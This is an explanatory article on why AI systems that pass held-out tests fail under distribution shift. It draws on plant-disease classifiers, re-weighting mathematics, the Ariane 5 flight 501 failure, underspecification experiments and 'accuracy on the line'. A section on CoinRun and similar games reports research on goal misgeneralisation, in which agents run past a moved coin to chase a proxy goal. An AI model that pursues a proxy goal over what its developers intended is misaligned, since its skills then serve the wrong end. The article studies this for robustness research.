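# Why AI systems that pass their tests fail in new settings, and how to learn from those failures

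## What testing measures and what it leaves out

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers use to build and test an AI system and the cases it handles in use. Developers usually take their test cases from the same source as their training cases, so a good score is evidence that the system works on cases from that source. Cases from a new hospital, city or group of users may differ, and some failures appear only there.

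In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained a neural network to recognise 14 crop species and 26 diseases using PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 leaf photographs. It correctly classified 99.35% of the photographs held back for testing. The photographs show picked leaves on grey or black sheets, according to *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition*. A farmer with a phone photographs a leaf still on the plant, among other leaves and in whatever light there is.

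PlantDoc, a later collection, contains pictures of that sort. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on PlantVillage has a disease F1 of 98.91% on PlantVillage but only 11.46% on PlantDoc. F1 is high only if the classifier finds most cases of a disease and is usually right when it names one. *AgriPath* (2026) similarly reports that networks trained only on laboratory images score above 96 on laboratory images and below 7 on field images, where random guessing scores 1.9. Both are benchmark results, but *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes the same weakness on photographs that farmers send to diagnostic services.

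*TinyCNN* (2026) maps which parts of a picture most influence the classifier's answer. On the field photographs, that influence shifts from the leaf to the background. The shift coincides with the fall in accuracy, so it is probably a cause, but this hasn't been proven.

### What a held-out set measures

A learning program adjusts a model until its outputs fit a set of cases with known answers, called the training data. Scoring the model on those same cases overstates its performance, because a flexible model can fit chance details as well as real patterns. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training, called the held-out set, and score the model on these. Most developers pick the held-out cases at random from a single collection. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, in the same proportions. *Preventing dataset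 shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) points out that a random split of one sample contains no distribution shift.

A random split can make a model score too high even on data from the source it was trained on. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) notes that PlantVillage contains several pictures of the same leaf, so near-copies can end up in both the training and test sets. The effect can be large. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) describes models that locate a person in a mine from a phone's magnetic sensor. The researchers cut each recorded walk into overlapping windows, and at the closest spacing, neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their measurements. When they spaced the windows fifty times further apart, the median score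 on the random split dropped by 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1, although part of that drop came from having less training data.

### Error under P and error under Q

Let $P$ be the distribution of cases in the development data and $Q$ the distribution of cases in use. A case is an input $x$ with a correct answer $y$, the model's answer is $f(x)$, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error under each distribution is

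$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The average loss on $n$ held-out cases estimates $R_P$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{R_P(1-R_P)/n}$. A hundred times as many cases make the estimate ten times as precise. They do nothing to bring $R_P$ closer to $R_Q$. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a held-out test as a contract about average performance on future data from $P$. (Many different models can meet that contract equally well and still behave differently elsewhere, which they call underspecification.)

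Suppose an image classifier is right on 98% of ordinary images and 60% of dim ones. If 1% of the test images are dim, it scores

$$0.99 \times 98\% + 0.01 \times 60\% = 97.6\%.$$

If 20% of the images in use are dim, it scores

$$0.80 \times 98\% + 0.20 \times 60\% = 90.4\%.$$

The same model makes four times as many errors in use as in testing because the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in a given use, is different. Ten thousand test images would put the standard error of the test accuracy at 0.15 percentage points and a million would put it at 0.015, but users would still get 90.4% accuracy. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift, in which the mix of groups changes while the cases within each group stay the same.

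Developers who know the new mix of images can correct the score without collecting new ones. They multiply the loss on each test image by $Q/P$, which is how often that kind of image appears in use divided by how often it appears in the test. A dim image then counts 0.20/0.01 = 20 times and an ordinary one 0.80/0.99 = 0.81 times, and the weighted accuracy is 90.4% on average. The corrected score is less precise, however. Ten thousand test images include only about a hundred dim ones, which now carry a fifth of the total weight, so the standard error rises to about one percentage point. With even fewer relevant cases, the correction can make the estimate worse. In a simulation in *Mandoline* (2021), where very few of the original cases resembled the new ones, the re-weighted estimate was further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

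Re-weighting fails if $P$ contains no dim images, because the ratio for a dim image would be 0.20/0. Ordinary images get a weight of 0.80, so the weighted error is 0.80 × 2% = 1.6%, while the true error is 9.6%. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that, for losses that are always above zero, the weighted error is lower than the true error for every model whenever $Q$ contains cases that $P$ lacks. Their remedy needs some labelled cases from $Q$. Dockès and colleagues give the medical example of a heart-failure dataset that includes only men, where re-weighting cannot make up for the missing women.

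All of this assumes that $Q$ is known, but before release it is usually a guess. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that chatbot users can type anything, so specifying a distribution mathematically gives no assurance that future conversations will follow it.

### Three kinds of shift

The repair for a shift depends on which part of the distribution has moved.

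In an input shift, or covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then sort cartoons, where a cat still counts as a cat. A model that has learned the relation between input and answer well may cope with new inputs, and simpler models are not safer here. Dockès and colleagues predicted who smoked among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using training and test groups with different age distributions. The flexible model beat the linear one with or without this shift. Re-weighting the training data helped the linear model and hurt the flexible one.

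The frequency of each outcome can also change while each outcome looks the same as before. This is called prior probability shift, and the standard example is a disease that is common in the development data but rare in the clinic. Suppose a model flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. If half the people in the test are ill, 90% of its alarms are right. If 1% of the people in the clinic are ill, about 8% are. Anyone who knows the new frequency can adjust the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule, but the adjustment may have a drawback. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied a system that can decline to answer user requests, some of which fell outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the precision of the old settings fell to 0.753. Exact re-weighting restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

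The hardest case is a change in the relation between the input and the correct answer, known as concept shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. An applicant who would have repaid before the change might default after it, even with the same income and debts. When the applications look the same as before, comparing old and new inputs will not reveal the problem. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that a model can recover only through further learning, possibly from newly labelled examples. Even new examples may not help much. In *Available Guardrails*, the recalibrated system declined every request under the more severe of two simulated changes.

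Groh (2022) writes in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* that most real shifts mix all three statistical categories. He thinks the categories describe a symptom, and that the cause lies in how people create, collect and select data. He wants developers to ask whom a task is for, when and where it takes place, and how it is measured.

### Why development data seldom cover the operating context

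The operating context is everything a system meets in use: inputs, people, equipment, rules, connected systems and the length of the task. Development data usually cover only the part that is convenient to collect. For example, laboratory leaf datasets have plain backgrounds and steady light, and *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) attributes some of the high scores on them to these conditions. Dockès and colleagues discuss a million-dollar contest in 2017 to predict lung cancer from scans. The people scanned had to be smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. Hospitals see many other patients, and the winning model could mistake some of their illnesses for cancer, a problem that more scans selected by the same rules would not fix.

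Training on field images as well as laboratory images helps. In *AgriPath*, networks of the same family trained on both scored about 70 to 75 on field photographs. Training on field images alone is less useful, and the evidence is mixed on how well it works for laboratory images. Networks trained this way scored about 13 on laboratory images in *AgriPath*, but a classifier trained on PlantDoc reached 31.87% on PlantVillage in *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*.

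Rare conditions are missing from test data for a related reason. If severely ill patients are hard to recruit, every research group will have too few of them, and a second, independently collected dataset may have too few as well. This weakens external validation, which is checking a finished model at a site that took no part in building it.

Equipment and people differ too. In the mine study, the median precision across 112 matched configurations was 0.992 on the random split, 0.797 with a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when the person was new as well. The random split was also a poor guide to which model to choose. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on it, those that ranked higher tended to do worse with a new phone or a new person. The models still had some use, though. When Platte and colleagues took unchanged models back into the mine 34 months later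 with a newer phone, 95% of the repeated trainings scored at least 0.39, more than sixteen times chance. Groh cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial systems that guess gender from faces. Every system misclassified less than 1% of light-skinned men, but the error rate for dark-skinned women was as high as 35%. The usual benchmarks had hidden this gap because most of their faces were light-skinned.

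Using a system can also change the conditions it was built for. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that using a predictor to inform a decision can change the relation between inputs and outcomes. For instance, if a hospital treats the patients a model flags, some of the predicted deteriorations never happen. A similar problem occurs when the development data record a decision that the model is meant to inform. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks will be missing if the model is used before a surgeon has examined the patient.

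Some harms are missing from the data because nobody logs them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of automated driving. California's reports list how often test cars disengaged their automation. A company can count disengagements accurately, but the count doesn't measure safety. A count of events also needs a figure for exposure, the number of times the system was in a situation where the event could have happened, because a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash.

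A gap in the data does not guarantee a failure. The leaf classifier in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* had the easier task of telling diseased leaves from healthy ones. It made one error on 772 held-out images, and on images from other sources it still caught 324 of 336 diseased leaves. That second check included no healthy leaves, so it could not reveal false alarms. The classifier also labelled an image of random noise "healthy".

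### When the model is only part of the failure

In October 2025 a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Omnilert, which makes the system, blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. On this account, the model failed by producing a wrong output for an unusual input.

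The school system had planned for such errors. According to its timeline, published in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*, the alert came at 7:04 pm, and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer anyway. She had not realised that it was cancelled, a spokesperson said in a report carried by ABC 17 News. The officer called local police, who drew their guns on the student. A more accurate model would have made this incident less likely, but no accuracy test on images, however large, would have measured whether a principal sees a cancellation. School officials responded by retraining staff, The Baltimore Banner reported, which addresses the procedure around the model.

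Five questions separate these issues in any one failure: what the developers tested and on whose cases, what differed in use, whether the model or something around it failed, who noticed, and whether the repair held when the same conditions returned.

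## Ariane 5: guidance software reused on a different rocket

All five questions can be answered clearly for the loss of Ariane 5 flight 501. On 4 June 1996, the new European rocket made its first flight, from Kourou in French Guiana, carrying four scientific satellites. About 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at 1.9 billion French francs, or about $370 million.

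The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES set up an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Search teams recovered both of the rocket's guidance units from swamp and savanna, and investigators read the data in their memories. When engineers later ran the guidance software on the flight's actual trajectory, it failed in the same way. The board considers the chain of events established beyond reasonable doubt (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Lions, 1996). No one can explain the leaf classifiers' failures with nearly as much certainty.

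### How the rocket lost its guidance

An inertial reference system measures a rocket's orientation and motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the main computer uses those measurements to steer the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems. Their design, and especially their software, was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

Before launch, an alignment program in each unit works out which way is down and which way is north, assuming the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4 a normal alignment took 45 minutes or more, so a brief hold late in the countdown could have made the rocket miss its launch window. The engineers therefore let the program run for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Ariane 4 crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it,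 but the project kept it so the two rockets would share software. The board presumes that people were reluctant to change software that worked. Because the feature was kept, the program ran for about 40 seconds after Ariane 5 lifted off.

During that time it calculated the horizontal bias, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The program converted the number from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. At 36.7 seconds after ignition, the value was too large and the conversion failed. According to de Dalmau and Gigou's 1997 ESA account, *Ariane-5*, the rocket was at Mach 0.53 after 30 seconds, slightly below the predicted 0.56, so an unusually fast flight did not cause the failure.

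The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore the boosters loose, and their separation triggered the self-destruct system.

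The failed conversion alone did not have to destroy the rocket, because the alignment program's results were of no use after lift-off. Lions and the board write that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". A unit cannot restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation is too difficult, so the shutdown disabled two units with working hardware.

### Why the engineers left the conversion unprotected

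Extra code can catch an out-of-range value before it stops the program, but that code uses processor time. The project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer. Its engineers looked for every operation that might fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four of them but not the other three, which included the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

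Leaving the horizontal bias unprotected was correct for Ariane 4. The board found that during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, the value cannot reach its limit and stays below it by an adequate margin. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) defends the decision, arguing that engineers who have proved that something cannot happen are entitled not to check for it. The trade-off was reasonable, but "proved" is too strong for the reasoning behind it, which was less complete than it should have been. The board saw no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off.

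The reasoning was also hard for anyone else to find. The source code did not explain why the three variables were left unprotected. Jézéquel and Meyer report that the 16-bit limit appeared only in an obscure part of a mission document. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the guidance unit, so its supplier worked from a specification that did not reveal the problem.

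Jézéquel and Meyer propose a precondition, a line of code stating what must be true before a routine runs. Here it would require that the horizontal bias not exceed a given maximum. They think a competent test team would have checked this condition for Ariane 5 and found the fault. The precondition probably would have helped, but only if someone had also calculated the horizontal bias for Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had left out.

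The board attributes the failure to "specification and design errors in the software". Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, disagrees. He points out that the flight would still have failed if a chip had done the conversion with the same 16 bits, and that nobody would have learned anything by calling it a hardware error. He thinks it was the system engineers' job to work out how fast the rocket would move sideways, because that is a question of physics. Much of this dispute is about which profession was at fault, but it matters for the repair because better programmers working from the same specification could have written the same unprotected conversion.

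### The tests that nobody ran

The guidance unit had passed rigorous equipment tests, some harsher than Ariane 5 required, but none simulated Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. No test bench can reproduce the accelerations of a launch, but engineers can simulate the flight by feeding artificial accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotates it. The board had no doubt that this test would have exposed the fault.

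There was a second opportunity at the facility where engineers simulated complete flights. They ran a large number of these simulations, including flights with abnormal trajectories, unusual atmospheric conditions and broken equipment. In all of them, software models stood in for the two guidance units. The project had originally planned to connect the real electronics but dropped the idea in 1992. The engineers gave four reasons:

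- The units should already count as fully qualified from their own tests.
- The facility could not generate test signals precise enough for the navigation software.
- Only a model could simulate the ways in which a unit might fail.
- The real unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made them difficult to connect.

The board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but still thought the project should have sacrificed some precision to test the real unit with the rest of the system. It said only that such a test "could" have detected the failure. Later simulations reproduced the accident, so the test probably would have detected it.

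Each group of tests therefore had a gap that the other might have filled. The flight simulations left out the real unit because it had passed its equipment tests, but those tests had not covered the trajectory because it was not in the specification. More simulated flights without the real unit would not have helped.

Nobody can test everything, so Jézéquel and Meyer are reluctant to blame testing. But the guidance software had not been tested under the conditions of the flight Ariane 5 was about to make.

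### Why the Ariane 4 record was no evidence on this point

The guidance unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, according to Tim Furniss, who covered the inquiry for the magazine Flight International. If each flight had the same probability $p$ of a guidance failure, the chance of 57 flights without one would be $(1-p)^{57}$, which is below 5% when $p$ is above about 5.1%. An engineer could therefore be fairly confident that the risk on another, similar Ariane 4 flight was no higher than about 5.1%.

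The calculation changes if $p$ is the probability of failure when the horizontal bias is above the 16-bit limit. The record includes no values that high, so the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^0 = 1$ whatever $p$ is. The record is therefore equally compatible with a unit that always handles such values correctly and one that always fails. It was useful evidence about parts of the unit that the new trajectory did not affect, but an old record is evidence about a particular behavior only if it includes the relevant conditions.

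Even a successful first flight of Ariane 5 might have hidden the fault. André Van Gaver, who headed ESA's Ariane 5 programme office, told FlightGlobal that the flight would probably have succeeded if the rocket had continued for another 8 seconds. "We would have been none the wiser", he said. By the board's timings, the alignment program would have switched off after closer to 10 seconds. The engineers would have had a successful flight but still no experience of what happened above the limit. A later rocket on a slightly different trajectory might then have failed, perhaps with a paying customer's satellite on board.

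### Two identical units, one fault

A backup is useful when the two units fail for unrelated reasons. If each had a one in a thousand chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns were independent, both would fail on one flight in a million. A backup is therefore a sensible guard against a broken wire or a faulty chip.

On flight 501 the two units ran the same software and sensed the same motion, so whatever stopped one would also stop the other. A shared fault, component or assumption that makes several systems fail is called a common cause. Le Lann notes that a design fault of this sort disables every identical unit, however many there are, and says the engineers needed either a proof that the design was correct or backups that differed from one another. Even different backups could have failed together, because two teams working from a specification without the Ariane 5 trajectory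 might both have assumed that 16 bits were enough.

The board traced the problem to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip breaks, it makes sense to shut the unit down and switch to the other one. The programme applied the same rule to software errors because its engineers trusted software until someone found a fault in it. The board wanted them to assume that software was faulty until it had been shown to be correct.

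### The recommendations and the next flight

The board made 14 recommendations. To address the chain of events directly, it recommended switching off the alignment program immediately after lift-off, running only the software needed in flight, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. It also asked for complete simulations before every mission, with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible, and for trajectory data to be included in the specifications and test requirements.

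The board also recommended that reviewers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, check the range of each variable, and state all restrictions on the use of a piece of equipment. It wanted the documents that justify design decisions to get as much attention as the code. It also wanted outside experts to take part in reviews and examine the substance of the arguments, since a reviewer can easily confirm that a check took place without asking whether it was the right one.

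ESA and CNES promised to act on all of this, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). De Dalmau and Gigou describe a plan of more than 40 actions. Engineers rewrote the guidance software so that alignment stopped at lift-off and an error no longer shut down the processor. If a processor did stop, the unit would hold its last valid values. They also equipped the simulation facility to run tests with a real guidance processor. Furniss reported that the new measures could cost up to $320 million, nearly as much as the accident.

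The second Ariane 5 flew on 30 October 1997. Its first-stage engine shut down slightly early, according to FlightGlobal's *Success of Ariane 5 buoys Europe despite low orbit*, but ESA's *Ariane-502* (1998) reports that the rocket performed well overall. The main anomaly was an excessive rolling force while the main engine was firing. The flight is good evidence that the revised system could guide an Ariane 5, but weaker evidence about how the software would handle another out-of-range value, because the engineers had switched off the calculation that produced the first one.

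### Where the comparison with learned systems breaks down

Flight 501 failed because its guidance software relied on an assumption about the environment that was true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The software was not trained on data, and it did what its programmers had written it to do. The failure therefore shows that a system can fail in a new setting without any of the usual weaknesses of machine learning, such as too little training data or a misleading pattern in it.

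In this case, engineers could state the assumption in one sentence: the horizontal bias stays within the 16-bit range for as long as the alignment program runs. They also listed the variables at risk and found seven. The project knew the new environment in advance, because it had calculated Ariane 5's trajectory long before the launch. One run of the real software on that trajectory would have shown the overflow.

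A reviewer who read all of a leaf classifier's code and every number in its network would not find a stated requirement for a grey background. Developers also cannot know in advance what photographs farmers will take, whereas Ariane 5 had a planned trajectory. They can still follow part of the board's advice by recording which crops, cameras and backgrounds their training photographs cover. This record describes only the data, though, and the network may have learned a rule that depends on something nobody thought to record.

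## Experiments: equal test scores, different behaviour outside the test

Two networks can learn different rules from the same photographs and still get the same score on a held-out set. In a simpler case, a model receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the correct output is $x_1$. The two numbers are always equal in the development data, which include the training and held-out sets. If the model computes $ax_1 + bx_2$, its output on those data is $(a+b)x_1$, so every choice with $a+b=1$ is perfect on both sets.

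Now suppose that in use $x_2 = -x_1$. The output becomes

$$ax_1 + b(-x_1) = (a-b)x_1.$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$ the output is $0.8x_1$, which is too small but has the right sign. With $a=0.4$ and $b=0.6$ it is $-0.2x_1$, which has the wrong sign every time. The held-out test does not distinguish these two models, a problem called underspecification. The second input is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the development data but not in general.

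The starting values of $a$ and $b$ determine which model training produces. Most networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the error. Because the two inputs are equal, every adjustment changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so $a-b$ keeps its starting value. A run that starts at $a=0.5$, $b=-0.3$ ends at 0.9 and 0.1, while a run that starts at 0.1 and 0.3 ends at 0.4 and 0.6. The starting values come from a random number generator, and developers usually pick its seed arbitrarily. Adding a million more cases with $x_1=x_2$ would not remove this dependence on the starting values, but adding one case with $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ and the answer 1 would, because only $a=1$ fits it.

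D'Amour and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with five infectious days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.35 with twenty days. The first epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once and the second with about 58%. In the paper's simulation, two fits to the same early data predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

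In these examples the model cannot tell the reliable feature from the shortcut. But models also pick up shortcuts when the reliable feature would be enough on its own. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies linear classifiers on tasks that should have been easy, and traces the problem to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a shortcut creates in the training data.

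### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in the kinds of networks companies were using in 2020. They trained the same network several times on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. Then they ran stress tests, whose examples are chosen to differ from the development data in a known way. If the models had all learned the same rule, their scores on these tests should have been about equal too.

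In the image experiments, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much larger collection. The stress tests were corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

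| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the held-out set, and a copy's held-out score did little to predict its score on corrupted images. But the seed accounts for only a small part of the fall in accuracy. Every copy did badly on pixelated images, and all did about equally badly on ObjectNet, so choosing the best copy would not have prevented the failure. D'Amour and colleagues point out that they varied little besides the seed, and that changing other arbitrary choices, such as the training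 schedule, would probably reveal larger differences.

The medical results are similar but come from fewer cases. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on 3,712 ordinary test images, by more than chance would easily explain. Two of the copies assigned similar probabilities to their diagnoses on four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the unfamiliar one. The evidence is weaker for ten copies of a skin-disease classifier. Their accuracy varied more than expected on one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), but one such result in four tests is not very surprising.

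The differences were easier to see in language models. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times from scratch and then adapted each version twenty times to several tasks. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, all hundred models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences that made the answer clear, and measured how strongly the models' answers correlated with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among quite different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the design.

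A last experiment used the hospital records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury. Fifteen models had similar scores on held-out data. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes affect what the records show about hospital routine more than what they show about the patient's condition, but the models got worse and their scores varied more from one model to another. When two models differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that flipped in one model were for different patients or at different times than those that flipped in the other.

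The same problem appears in a more recent medical study. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 people treated for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect survival to stay the same or fall as the cancer's stage rises, all else being equal. A neural network and a model built from decision trees, trained on the same data, broke this rule in different ways. Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about which such rules should hold and built the answers into the decision-tree model, which performed as well as before. We would expect this result from underspecification, because if many models fit equally well, ruling out the implausible ones should not lower test performance. However, this method works only for rules that someone knows to state.

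### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The computer generated many different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

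The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, just as $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same value. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them for something other than what its developers rewarded. They think this could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage.

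An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so reaching it in many levels need not mean partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

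Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour with several random seeds. Comparing more trained copies exposed the differences among the image classifiers, but it would have revealed nothing here. Both rules fit the training levels, yet training kept producing "go right", apparently because that rule is easier to learn. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the intended rule.

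Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the researchers had varied the cheese's position over quite a large area. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed the reward.

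Sometimes the training data do not determine which answer is correct in a new setting. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A developer who cared about shape would call this a failure, but the target in training was always both yellow and a line, so the agent could not have learned which feature mattered.

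### When the held-out score is a good guide

Despite these results, held-out scores can help predict accuracy outside the test. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and measured each model's accuracy on its own held-out set and on data from a different source. They rescaled the accuracies with the probit function, which stretches values near 0% and 100%, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

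A perfect straight-line fit has an $R^2$ of 1. For 1,060 models trained on the small pictures in CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newer collection made in a similar way, $R^2$ was 0.997. For satellite images taken in later years, it was 0.984, even though the researchers scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst. For wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 0.536 among those trained from scratch.

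The pattern held for methods ranging from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. Models trained on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line, with those trained on more data further up it. Where such a line exists, improving the held-out score is a sensible way to improve performance elsewhere. Miller and colleagues can therefore reasonably reply to D'Amour and colleagues that the differences between copies of one model, though they may be unpredictable, are often small compared with the differences between good and poor models.

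Miller and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the cases in two classes form clouds of points centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. The shift scales the centres by $\alpha$, pushes them a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. Substituting the new values gives

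$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every model. The second differs between models, but a random direction in $d$ input dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so this term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy drops to about 81.5% and one with 99% drops to about 94.8%, so the more accurate model stays ahead.

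The argument depends on the shift being unrelated to what the models have learned. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the shift reverses exactly the input on which the models disagree, so the second term doesn't shrink and the line disappears.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. The clearest is Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images used to test tumour detection. The images come from several hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

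Noise was another exception. $R^2$ was 0.44 when they added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, but rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, as their theory predicts. The effect of a disturbance therefore depends on its structure as well as its size.

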